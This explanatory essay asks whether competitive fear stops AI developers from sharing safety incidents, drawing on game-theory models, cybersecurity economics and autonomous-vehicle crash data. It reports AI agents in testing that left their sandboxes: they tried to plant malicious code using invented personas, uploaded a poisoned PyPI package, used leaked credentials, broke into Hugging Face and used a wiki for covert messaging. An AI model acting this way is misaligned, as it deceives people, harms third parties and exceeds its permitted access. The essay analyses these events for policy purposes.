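# Whether competitive fear over data control blocks the sharing of AI safety incidents

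## AI safety incidents and the ways firms can share them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, learn how their systems fail mainly by testing them and reading records of their behavior. Each company keeps its own records, but a flaw that one finds may also be present in a rival's model, so there is a clear safety reason to share what they learn. One common explanation for why companies hold back is competitive fear, the expectation that a rival will use shared data to gain on them. Makers of self-driving cars have rarely shared crash data with one another, partly for that reason. It is an open question whether the same fear restrains AI developers, or whether lawsuits, antitrust law, cost and embarrassment matter more.

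A test in July 2026 produced the kind of incident that can be shared. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running hacking exercises in which an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, had to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. AISI had left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, an agent running Mythos 5, a Claude model from the American developer Anthropic, went onto the real internet and tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer of the project to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within an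 hour and then reviewed all 122 runs, which covered seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but no resulting harm.

The tester discovered the event, and the developer learned of it from outside the company. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting site where the agent had acted, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had told the police.

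On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why the model had acted as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, which rivals would want to know. But the case is weak evidence about Anthropic's own willingness to disclose, because a government body made the first announcement. Incidents that the developers found themselves that summer are stronger evidence.

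A *safety incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or behaved in a way that could have caused serious harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The July event was both, and AISI (2026) still called it serious. A test at Anthropic went beyond a near miss. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database, as Anthropic reported in an assessment of four other Claude incidents. In practice, people use "near miss" loosely. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, applied the term to two attacks on its own systems, although the thieves in one of them ran up a substantial bill.

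*Evaluation data* means the tasks, transcripts and scores from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In AISI's case, that included the hacking challenge and, by The Record's count, more than 212,000 messages. A company can describe an incident on one page without revealing much about how it builds its models, but the transcripts, which include the model's reasoning at each step, may reveal much more.

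### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "sharing" for three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six large AI developers exchange safety and security information, distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions, and helps everyone involved learn and prevent trouble. Incident reporting takes place within a set period after a specific event. It usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response takes place in real time once someone has identified an incident. Its direction depends on the circumstances, and its purpose is to contain and repair the damage.

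AISI's shutdown of its tests was incident response, and so were the longer repairs described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. Publishing the lessons for other evaluators was partly information sharing, although AISI released them to everyone and received nothing in exchange.

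The scheme's treatment of near misses is contentious. The Forum holds that voluntary channels generally suit them better than compulsory reports, because a broad legal duty would make serious incidents harder to spot and discourage companies from talking to one another. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by contrast, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use an episode from the same month to argue that governments need to hear of such events sooner. OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena argue that state reporting laws may not have covered even this, since most of the legal triggers require grave harm to have already happened. The Forum's preference should be treated somewhat skeptically, since its members are the companies that would have to file the reports. But its worry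 about incentives is reasonable, because companies will talk to their peers less if doing so creates a legal duty.

It also matters who receives the information. A rival can use it to fix the same flaw, and perhaps to copy something. A neutral host, which runs a common store of safety data and does not compete with the contributors, can pass on the lesson without naming the source. METR's role at Anthropic was close to this, since Anthropic let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators, but METR was examining one company's incidents and was not running a common store. A government can demand answers. Three days after AISI's announcement, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about a similar break-in by one of its models, asking which federal agencies the company had notified, when, and why it had not disclosed any earlier cases. The public is the widest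 audience, and it includes rivals, attackers and potential plaintiffs. It also depends on what others choose to release. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, built its entry on the AISI case from four published reports.

That summer, rivals might also have told each other about a shared contractor's mistakes. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, a testing contractor, had mistakenly given models internet access in exercises for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta blamed its own incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic's earliest case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so it could not have warned Irregular's other clients in January. A warning then might have led them to check their set-ups.

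### Six reasons to withhold, and how to tell them apart

A company that knows about an incident and keeps quiet could have several motives. The Forum's brief lists three fears together: regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. A company's own explanation is weak evidence of its motive, since calling information proprietary sounds better than admitting it is embarrassing. Its conduct is a better guide, especially any difference between what it tells one audience and what it tells another.

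A company driven by competitive fear would be expected to tell a government or a neutral host, under a promise of confidentiality, things it refuses to tell a rival. It would describe the incident but withhold anything a competitor could use in development, such as training methods, test tasks and full transcripts, and it would share more as the information became outdated. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this pattern. It gave METR confidential access, as the pattern predicts, but it also published the transcript of the PyPI attack, which OpenAI or anyone else could study. However, Anthropic chose which transcript to publish, and one transcript is a small release for a company that had just searched about 481 million.

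Damage to reputation is easy to confuse with competitive fear, because customers who lose confidence in one developer may go to another. But a company worried about its reputation fears people learning that an incident happened, whereas competitive fear is about what rivals could do with the data. A company protecting its reputation should therefore be more willing to discuss incidents privately, even with rivals, than publicly, and should go public once someone else is about to or competitors have admitted to the same thing. The order of events in July and August largely fits this pattern. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure and that Meta confirmed its incident after a news site had reported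 it. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted in the article, said security was becoming more important in how companies choose technology suppliers, so a damaged reputation could lose a developer business. But the sequence also fits companies simply not knowing about their incidents, as Anthropic didn't until OpenAI's news prompted it to look.

Fear of legal liability is likely to affect what a company investigates and writes down, as well as what it publishes. Courts can order a company to hand over its documents, so a company that fears liability is likely to be guarded with every audience and to open up where the law protects those who come forward. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, includes a warning that companies might hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically led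 to punishment.

The closest thing to direct evidence on liability is an episode that OpenAI had not made public, in which its agents turned a German wiki site into a message board for themselves. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look harder at such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. Even if the four people are right, their account is weak evidence that liability was the reason, because company lawyers also protect trade secrets and reputations.

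OpenAI also cited the lack of a standard for when and how to disclose such events, a reason that fits none of the usual motives. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* covers that statement with some skepticism. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months. If it keeps publishing reports, including unflattering ones that no journalist has already found, the lack of a standard will look like a real obstacle.

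Antitrust law restricts coordination between competitors, so it can explain only why companies might not share incidents directly with each other. A company worried about antitrust would still brief governments and publish as usual, but it would avoid direct exchanges with rivals or involve lawyers heavily in them. It would exchange more once an authority had declared the practice acceptable. The Forum says it designed its sharing arrangements to comply with antitrust law. Its members evidently took the risk seriously and then went ahead, which suggests that antitrust law has shaped their exchanges more than it has prevented them.

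Some incident details would help attackers. A developer worried about this should announce the incident but withhold the working attack method until there is a fix, except from those who need it early to defend themselves, including rivals. AISI did not name the targeted software project, though perhaps only to spare its maintainers. If a company is still silent long after it has repaired a flaw that threatens nobody else, the risk of helping attackers is no longer a good explanation for its silence. Arnold and Llerena accept that hazardous details and intellectual property leaks are real concerns, but they point out that outside experts, including some employed by OpenAI's competitors, had been invaluable in making sense of the Hugging Face breach.

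The work of preparing data includes finding something to share. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a relevant set. A wider search scanned 481 million and picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. If the amount of work is the main obstacle, a company's own staff should also lack the information, small developers should share less than large ones, and tools that reduce the work should lead to more sharing. The work involved explains the silence about the January case well, but it explains silence after July less well, because Anthropic managed the search once it had a reason to.

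Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, limiting it to roughly the week of the event and giving the reviewers a few days on site. Anthropic's agreement with METR ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The two companies compete for many of the same customers, so their shared rivalry cannot by itself explain why Anthropic opened its records further. The incidents also differed, and each company may have judged its own exposure differently.

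### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are an older case with many of the same features. The companies compete by training machine-learning systems on driving data that each keeps private, and when the systems fail, people outside the companies get hurt. The industry has also existed long enough to show how rivals handle safety data when disclosure is voluntary and when the law requires it.

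The parallel with car crashes is weakest on visibility. A car company that withholds crash data is usually withholding details of an event that others already know about, whereas an AI developer can often withhold the fact that there was an event. A crash leaves damage at a known place and time, often with witnesses, but many AI failures leave nothing that a bystander would notice. According to Transformer, detection in the summer's cases took at least several days and sometimes months. AI failure rates are also harder to work out than crash rates, because there is no agreed equivalent of miles driven. AISI counted ten bad runs in 122, but it warned that it could not say how likely such behavior was under other conditions. Even people who have read the transcripts may change their minds about what happened. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and later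 concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

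## Why a firm may withhold safety data that would help everyone

Two rival firms can each decide to withhold their safety data even when both would gain from exchanging it. In a simple model, each firm holds records of its own safety incidents and decides, without a binding agreement, whether to give them to the other. Receiving the rival's records is worth v to a firm, because it can then fix a flaw before the flaw causes trouble. Giving away its own records is worth g, because they can help the rival avoid accidents, and an accident at either firm hurts both, for instance by scaring customers away from the whole industry.

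Sharing also costs the firm c = k + x + l, where k is the rival's commercial gain at the firm's expense, x is the design knowledge that leaks with the records, as it can with driving data, and l is the added legal liability. Competitive fear covers k and x but not l. Including embarrassment and the work of preparing data would increase c without changing the argument. The last column of the table uses made-up figures of v = 5, g = 1.5, k = 1, x = 2 and l = 1, so c = 4.

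| What happens | Payoff to the firm | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | v + g − c | 2.5 |
| The firm shares alone | g − c | −2.5 |
| The firm only receives | v | 5 |
| Neither firm shares | 0 | 0 |

If its rival shares, a firm gets v by withholding and v + g − c by sharing. If the rival withholds, the firm gets 0 by withholding and g − c by sharing. In both cases withholding leaves it better off by c − g, so it withholds whenever c is greater than g. But both firms do better when both share than when neither does, as long as c is less than g + v. When g < c < g + v, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the best choice for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With the figures above, both withhold and get nothing, although each would get 2.5 if both shared. A firm that free-rides, by withholding while its rival shares, would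 get 5.

If c were below g, firms would share without prompting. If c were above g + v, both firms would prefer no exchange, though the public might still be worse off without one, since the payoffs count only the firms' owners.

A refusal to share shows only that c is greater than g. If l were 3 and x were 0, every number in the table would be the same, but liability would account for most of the cost. So the model can explain why firms withhold data, but we can't use it to determine whether competitive fear is the reason.

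### What would make sharing pay

Firms that exchange data repeatedly can exclude a partner that stops contributing. Suppose a firm weights each period's payoff at a fraction w of the previous period's. Sharing forever is then worth 2.5 / (1 − w), while cheating brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as cheating if w is at least 0.5. The general condition is that w is at least (c − g) / v. A company that expects the race with its rivals to end within a year or two might have a w below this threshold.

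Rivals do make this kind of exchange. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, and found that ten traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free. They expected something in return, and a manager at one firm, Chaparral, said it would not admit visitors from companies that refused visits from Chaparral.

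Von Hippel explained the trade by comparing the value of know-how that both firms hold with the extra profit from being the only firm to hold it. Trading is profitable in the long run if the first is larger, which is the condition v > c − g above. The extra profit can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told his team that they normally swapped know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and resumed once someone had won it. This is good evidence that competition can shut down an exchange, though it rests on the engineers' own accounts. Most of the know-how was also minor, and a competent engineer could have worked it out independently. Firms may be less willing to share an incident record, because it can also serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

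A penalty for withholding would also work if the expected penalty were above 2.5, the amount a firm gains by keeping its data. If the authorities catch only half of the firms that withhold, the fine has to be above 5. Penalties in reporting laws may be well below what a large company gains by staying silent. Forced disclosure also may not be worth its cost. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) summarizes a 2015 model of compulsory breach reporting by Laube and Böhme, in which audits and sanctions improve overall welfare only under certain conditions, such as when firms are highly interdependent and disclosure costs little.

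The third remedy is to reduce what a firm loses by sharing. If a data pool could remove k and x entirely, c would fall to 1, below g, and each firm would share whatever the other did. Removing only k would leave c at 3, and removing only x would leave it at 2, so neither would be enough. Legal immunity alone would leave c at 3, but combining it with protection for design knowledge would lower c to 1. These results depend on the assumption that x is the largest part of c. In an industry where l was the largest, protecting trade secrets would achieve little without legal protection.

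### Why the leader may stay out

So far both firms have had equally useful data. Now suppose one is well ahead and has already found most of the flaws in its rival's records, so its v is only 1. If both firms share, the leader's payoff is 1 + 1.5 − 4, or −1.5, so it would prefer to have no pool at all. The threat of exclusion can't make it share, because the weight it puts on the future would have to be at least 2.5, and nobody values the future more than twice as much as the present. A penalty above 2.5 would still make it contribute, but it would be worse off than with no scheme, so it would have reason to lobby against the law. The rival could pay it to join, since the rival gains 2.5 from a full exchange and the leader loses only 1.5. Removing k and x would also make the leader willing to join.

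Von Hippel's one exception, Quanex, partly fits this pattern. The company said it didn't trade because it had nothing to learn from the other minimills, although some of his interviewees disputed that. It also said its real competitors were makers of specialty steel. If so, k should have been small when it dealt with minimills, and a low v better explains its refusal. But Nucor and Chaparral, which had the largest in-house development efforts in the sample, both traded. A company that is ahead in general can still have something to learn, particularly about failures, which it may not have run into yet.

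A leader might also join if it got more out of the pool than the others did. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that compete on the accuracy of their predictive models. A more accurate model attracts more customers to a firm and leads more of them to buy. Under the proposed contract, the firm with the most data receives everything the others have, while each of the others receives only enough to keep its market share the same relative to its rivals. All the firms gain by the same percentage, because better predictions turn more visitors into buyers. In simulations using Expedia hotel bookings, profits rose by 8% to 68%. The smallest gain came with two very unequal firms and an easy prediction task.

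The contract addresses lost market share, but it assumes that sharing data creates no liability and leaks no designs. It also suits a safety pool poorly, because keeping the leader ahead would mean withholding warnings from weaker firms, which may need them most.

### The economics of sharing security information

Economists have studied a similar problem in cybersecurity since the early 2000s, after the US government encouraged industries to set up centers for sharing information about attacks. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of their security information to share. They deliberately leave out competition by assuming that a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other. In the terms used above, k and g are both zero, and the model includes no separate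 cost for leaks or liability.

Gordon and colleagues find that a firm has a reason to withhold information even when every cost of sharing is zero, a case in which the simple model would leave it indifferent. When one firm shares more, its partner can spend less on its own security, and then has less of value to share in return. Each firm therefore does better by sharing less, and in the end neither shares anything. If an outside body could enforce sharing at no cost, both firms would be better off, but they would still spend too little on security because neither considers how its spending benefits the other.

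This means that rivals could fail to share even without competitive fear. The simple model omits this effect because it treats v, the value of a rival's data, as fixed, although that value depends on how hard the rival looks for problems. An AI developer that could count on others' test results might run fewer tests of its own. Sharing can even make a firm less secure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that would lose 100 in a breach cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because its savings exceed the increase in its expected loss.

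The paper proposes charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then have the same interest as the group. But whoever runs the scheme must be able to verify the losses and know how spending affects risk, which would be difficult with AI incidents. The paper also cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the new centers. These results fit the prediction, but fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would explain them equally well. Direct tests were still scarce in 2017, when *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme) reviewed the field and found that many theoretical papers assumed sharing was beneficial, often without empirical validation.

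*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) puts competition back into the model and surprisingly finds that firms share more when customers can more easily substitute one firm's product for the other's. In this model, two firms choose their security spending and how much to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks a leak that drives away some of its own customers, but sharing also makes customers more confident in its rival. The rival can then raise its price, which lets the first firm charge more as well. This benefit is largest when the products are close substitutes, because the firms would otherwise undercut each other most. The firm therefore recovers part of what the simple model counts as a loss, k.

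The result depends on some strong assumptions. Sharing has to increase demand for the rival's product, and one firm's security spending can't take too many customers from the other. If sharing reduces the rival's demand, the firms share nothing. If shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, the rival can cut its prices, and the incentive to share weakens. Frontier AI developers would have some interest in their rivals' safety if customers who hear of an incident lose confidence in AI agents generally, but much less if those customers just switch to another developer. Softer price competition is also a smaller reward for sharing where developers compete more on what their models can do than on price.

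Gal-Or and Ghose also find that larger firms share more, because they have more sales over which to spread the benefit. This is compatible with the example of the leader, which is reluctant to share because it has little to learn. A company could be large and also have little to learn. In their conclusion, Gal-Or and Ghose mention a preliminary finding that the firm better able to use shared information may have less reason to share its own.

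### More firms, and reports that nobody can check

With more than two firms, a contributor gets several sets of records in return for its own. Naghizadeh and Liu extend the dilemma to any number of firms and find that full sharing becomes easier to justify as the group grows, although each firm still does better in a single round by withholding. A larger group could therefore give the leader a reason to join. With three rivals whose records were each worth 1 to it, the leader's payoff from full sharing would be 3 + 1.5 − 4, or 0.5. This assumes that the rivals' records don't overlap and that giving data to three rivals harms the leader no more than giving it to one. If k grew with each additional recipient, the leader's gain could easily disappear.

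Members can exclude cheats only if someone notices the cheating. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that members can check one another only imperfectly, or that an outside monitor publishes imperfect ratings. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full sharing with such a monitor, or without one if they can tell each other whom they suspect. The proof depends on firms that conceal information being suspected more often than firms that share it honestly. That is a reasonable assumption for data breaches, which customers or attackers may reveal, but less so for AI incidents that leave no trace outside the company.

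A firm can also contribute selectively. In the hotel-booking tests, Colin-Mourre and colleagues found that understating its data raised a firm's profit by at most 0.04% if it was the only one doing so, and 1.4% if two firms did. But they treat every record as equally informative, so a firm can hide only how much data it has. Incident records vary enormously in what they reveal. A developer could appear generous by sharing hundreds of routine near misses while withholding the one that shows how it trains its models, or the one most likely to end in court.

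Outright false reports are even harder to deal with. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that firms share truthful information, but concede that this may not hold without extra incentives. They cite a 1993 study by Ziv of trade associations whose members report their production costs. Members had a reason to understate those costs so that competitors would leave them more of the market. Ziv proposed a fee that fell as the reported cost rose, but this depends on knowing which way members will want to lie, and a firm reporting safety incidents might either play down its own failures or exaggerate a hazard to slow its rivals.

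## What driving data reveals to rivals and how its control shaped the self-driving car industry

Outsiders can't easily tell how much design knowledge a company gives away with its safety records. The people who handle the records are better placed to judge, and in 2023 Hauke Sandhaus, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang, Wendy Ju and Qian Yang of Cornell University interviewed twelve of them. *My Precious Crash Data*, the resulting study, came out in April 2025 and appeared in a journal that October. It covers safety-critical data, meaning records of crashes, near-crashes and other dangerous moments. Kelley (2025), in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, quotes Sandhaus as saying he had expected the companies to have much more in common. Instead, each had built its own dataset, and they shared little knowledge.

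Six of the twelve participants worked for established carmakers or their suppliers, and six worked for organizations that specialize in autonomous driving, including one university. Their jobs included managing a labeling team, designing computer vision and studying how pedestrians behave. None of the listed jobs was in law or public relations, so the sample leaves out the people most likely to worry about lawsuits and news coverage. The researchers recruited through professional contacts because companies were protective of their intellectual property, which made open recruitment difficult.

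The researchers held video interviews of 50 to 90 minutes, asking participants how they worked with safety-critical data, what they thought about sharing it with the wider community of designers and researchers, and what practices they would prefer. Two researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. The question about sharing was broad. An employee who would refuse to publish a dataset might still agree to a confidential exchange with one rival.

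### What a crash record can give away

Most interviewees did not want their companies to make the data public, mainly because it would show how they design their cars. They described four kinds of knowledge that a rival could extract from it.

The industry has no standard definition of a dangerous event, so each company has to choose its own, and its choice is evident from when and where it collects data. One computer-vision engineer said his team used a person lying on the ground as the sign of a serious collision with a bicycle or motorcycle, because the rider usually ends up there. A rival that saw the team's data could copy the idea.

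Some of the secrets that driving data could reveal have little to do with safety. Rivals could learn about a company's machine-learning infrastructure, the systems it uses to store data and train models. The way a company collects and labels data gives clues to the structure of its models, and one engineer thought an outsider could also work out the design of the sensors. A research engineer at a carmaker said that much of his company's data came from prototypes with features, software and sensors that had never gone into production, and the company could not share any of those datasets.

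Failure modes, the situations in which a system tends to go wrong, are closer to the purpose of sharing safety data. A labeling manager described going through every image on which a model had failed and working out why. Her team then added more images of that situation to the training set and repeated the process until the model stopped failing. Anyone who could see which images the team had added would know where the model had been weak and roughly how the team had fixed it. A rival could learn much the same from a frontier AI developer's collection of failed tests.

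The last kind of knowledge concerns legal liability. The research engineer said many rare events involve drivers doing something illegal, and interviewees mentioned drivers looking at their phones. Releasing the records would raise the question of who was to blame, and customers might stop letting the company collect data from their cars. Interviewees also thought that owning more data gave a company more responsibility to make its vehicles safer.

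Sandhaus and colleagues group all four as design knowledge, but they fall under different costs in the two-firm model. Safety definitions and infrastructure belong to x, the leak of design knowledge, and questions of blame belong to l, the added legal liability. Failure modes belong to both, since rivals, plaintiffs' lawyers and journalists would all want a list of known weaknesses. The interviews therefore point to more mixed motives than the researchers' emphasis on competition suggests.

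### Privacy, and the work of finding rare events

Earlier researchers had identified privacy as a major barrier to sharing street footage. The interviewees took legal privacy protections seriously but thought companies could handle them. Most already blurred the faces of people on the road, and some had proposed or adopted stronger protections. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may be just a distraction or an excuse.

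This view gets some support from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo publishes a large collection of street recordings and, according to its *FAQ*, blurs faces and license plates in the images, so a company that wants to publish street footage can evidently find a way. Footage of a fatal crash may be harder to anonymize, because the date and place can identify the victim even if faces are blurred. A privacy lawyer might have taken the problem more seriously than these engineers did.

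The interviewees gave a similar answer about the volume of data. Their companies already reduced it, combined it or processed it locally, and could do the same before sharing it. Finding the important events was much more work. Raw logs have no label for a near miss or a failed handover to a human driver, so anyone studying these events has to define them and then search for them. An infrastructure manager said there was no easy way to look up the twenty situations in which a vehicle had struggled most.

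Companies therefore put a lot of effort into the search. Some remotely instruct their cars to record a particular situation, such as vehicles overtaking in tunnels. They also collect *disengagements*, the moments in testing when a self-driving system hands control to a human or a human takes it, along with comments from safety drivers. They build search tools, hire contractors and sometimes buy start-ups. The labeling manager's company at first outsourced its labeling but later built an in-house department of 600 to 700 people.

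This work makes a log more valuable. Many of the interviewees said that identifying a safety problem could take more time and money than solving it, so a rival that received the selected and labeled events would avoid much of that work. The company has already spent the money, so it isn't an added expense of sharing, as preparing a new report would be, but it does increase what a rival would gain without paying. Interviewees also said that companies can take a long time to learn what a dataset is worth and tend to hold on to the data until they know.

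### Twelve people who saw the benefits

All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One found it crazy, and senseless for the economy as a whole, that so many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting the same data. Yet none of them could imagine companies treating safety data as a public good and competing on something else. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. Another said everybody hopes to have the only dataset with the secret information.

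This resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the case of a leader that has nothing to learn. Many interviewees thought their own company was ahead in some specialty, such as labeling or fast testing, but they also said no company was ahead in everything. If they were right, each company had something to gain from the others' records.

Several said they would be more willing to share with academic partners, because doing so would help their reputation and expose them less to competitors. This preference fits fear of competitors better than fear of lawsuits, because a court can order a university to hand over records too. But Sandhaus and colleagues report that sharing data is political even inside a single company. Coworkers aren't commercial rivals, so some of the reluctance must come from something else, perhaps from teams protecting their own work.

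The twelve interviews show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is across the industry. The evidence is also entirely self-reported, as the researchers observed no decisions about sharing data. People who select and label data for a living may be inclined to value it highly. Sandhaus and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through contacts may have favored people who were more open about company practices, and that the sample represents a Western viewpoint. The timing may also have affected the answers, since Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had recently closed and Waymo was laying off staff.

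At least one of the researchers, Ju, also co-wrote *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues that the law should require companies to share detailed data from their test vehicles, with more detail for disengagements, near-crashes and crashes. Researchers who favor disclosure may be quicker to call privacy an excuse, though this is no reason to dismiss the interviews.

The belief that safety data is a competitive asset predates the study. Chicago Policy Review's *A Data-Sharing Framework To Ensure Self-Driving Cars Are Road-Ready* (2019) reports that carmakers were reluctant to share such data because safety is what makes a self-driving car commercially viable. Its example is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky and drove into it, killing the occupant. Tesla said it had fixed the problem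 but didn't explain the problem or the fix. Withholding those details would have kept the solution from rivals, but concern about legal claims over the death could also explain the silence.

### Public datasets and their licenses

Some companies publish driving data, and how they do it is better evidence of their motives than interviews are. Lyft and Argo AI had already released datasets when Waymo opened its own in 2019, MIT Technology Review reported at the time. The interviewees had little use for such releases in their daily design work. They used public datasets mainly to compare algorithms, support training and gain visibility for their work, and none reported designing a car with safety-critical data from outside.

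One likely reason is that public datasets consist mostly of ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, a paper from Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticize the benchmarks for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns raw sensor data into a planned path, for this reason. To fill the gap, they released 4,021 recordings, about twelve hours in all, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. These include construction zones, debris on the road and special vehicles, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a similar dataset from Germany. Motional (2026), Hyundai's self-driving subsidiary, announced nuReasoning, a public dataset of rare situations, in September 2026.

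These releases weaken the claim that companies never share data on rare events, which the interviewees regarded as the valuable part. But recording a difficult scene is different from recording a system's failure in it. Waymo says in its FAQ that its open dataset mixes human and autonomous driving without labeling which is which, so nobody can use it to judge how a real vehicle performs. Waymo also says the dataset is only a fraction of the data it uses to train its own system.

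Waymo's public data reveals little about how its self-driving system fails, which is what other developers would most need to know for safety. Fear of rivals could explain the omission, but so could fear that journalists or plaintiffs would count the company's errors. Waymo says it designed the dataset for research on general problems, such as recognizing objects and predicting how they will move.

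Embarrassment is a much less plausible explanation for the terms of use. The license from Waymo (2025) allows research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experiments. It forbids using the data, or any model trained on it, to help operate a vehicle, to run a service for customers or for any other mainly commercial purpose. According to the FAQ, a researcher at a technology company may experiment with the data and publish the resulting algorithms, but an engineer at a self-driving car company may not use it to train a prototype for a car on a test track, even as a placeholder until the company has collected enough data of its own.

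Users also agree not to bring claims against Waymo over their rights in anything they develop with the data, including trained models. Waymo can therefore build on improvements that users publish without risking a lawsuit from them, while its rivals can't use its data in their cars.

This is some of the clearest evidence that commercial advantage affects what a company shares. A rival's prototype on a test track doesn't threaten anyone's privacy more than a researcher's copy does, and the license separately disclaims Waymo's liability. But wanting a commercial advantage doesn't always mean fearing rivals. Waymo invites anyone who wants a commercial license to get in touch, so it may be willing to sell rivals access to the data. The license also bans using the data for litigation, perhaps because Waymo worries about lawsuits over crashes. But the same clause mentions licensing and enforcement,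 so Waymo may have had patent disputes in mind.

### Waymo v. Uber

The industry's best-known fight over trade secrets began in February 2017, when Waymo sued the ride-hailing company Uber. A *trade secret* is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Waymo alleged that Uber had obtained its secrets by buying Otto, a self-driving truck company founded by former Waymo employee Anthony Levandowski. According to Quartz, Waymo said Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files. The dispute was over lidar, which maps a car's surroundings with laser pulses. Waymo's side originally wanted $1.86 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber and Waymo trade theft battle ends in surprise $245M settlement* (2018).

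The companies settled on 9 February 2018, the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million, and no cash. It also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, although Fortune (2018) noted that the lawsuit had covered only hardware secrets. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, conceded in a statement that the company should have handled its purchase of Otto differently (FreightWaves, *Uber reaches settlement with Waymo in trade secrets trial*). A columnist in Fortune (2018) thought Waymo had to prove that Uber had stolen its technology and used it, and he doubted that Uber had done so.

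The case shows that a self-driving company will fight hard to protect technical knowledge, but it is weak evidence about safety data. Waymo accused a departing employee of taking files, and the dispute did not involve a shared crash record. Waymo also didn't stop sharing because of the case. It released its open dataset the year after the settlement, and by 2026 its robotaxis were carrying Uber's customers in Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies may still have learned from the lawsuit that misuse is hard to prove once a rival has the information, which would give them more reason to withhold data than to rely on a contract that limits its use.

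### Whether control of data shaped the industry

Vertical integration means one company carries out several stages of production itself. In this industry, a fully integrated company would record the roads, label the data, write the driving software and run the taxis. Secrecy could have encouraged this, because if nobody shares data, every company needs its own fleet and labeling department, and only the richest can afford them. The interviews fit this account, since the interviewees all worked mainly with data their own company had collected. One said that even the biggest companies "still only have their data".

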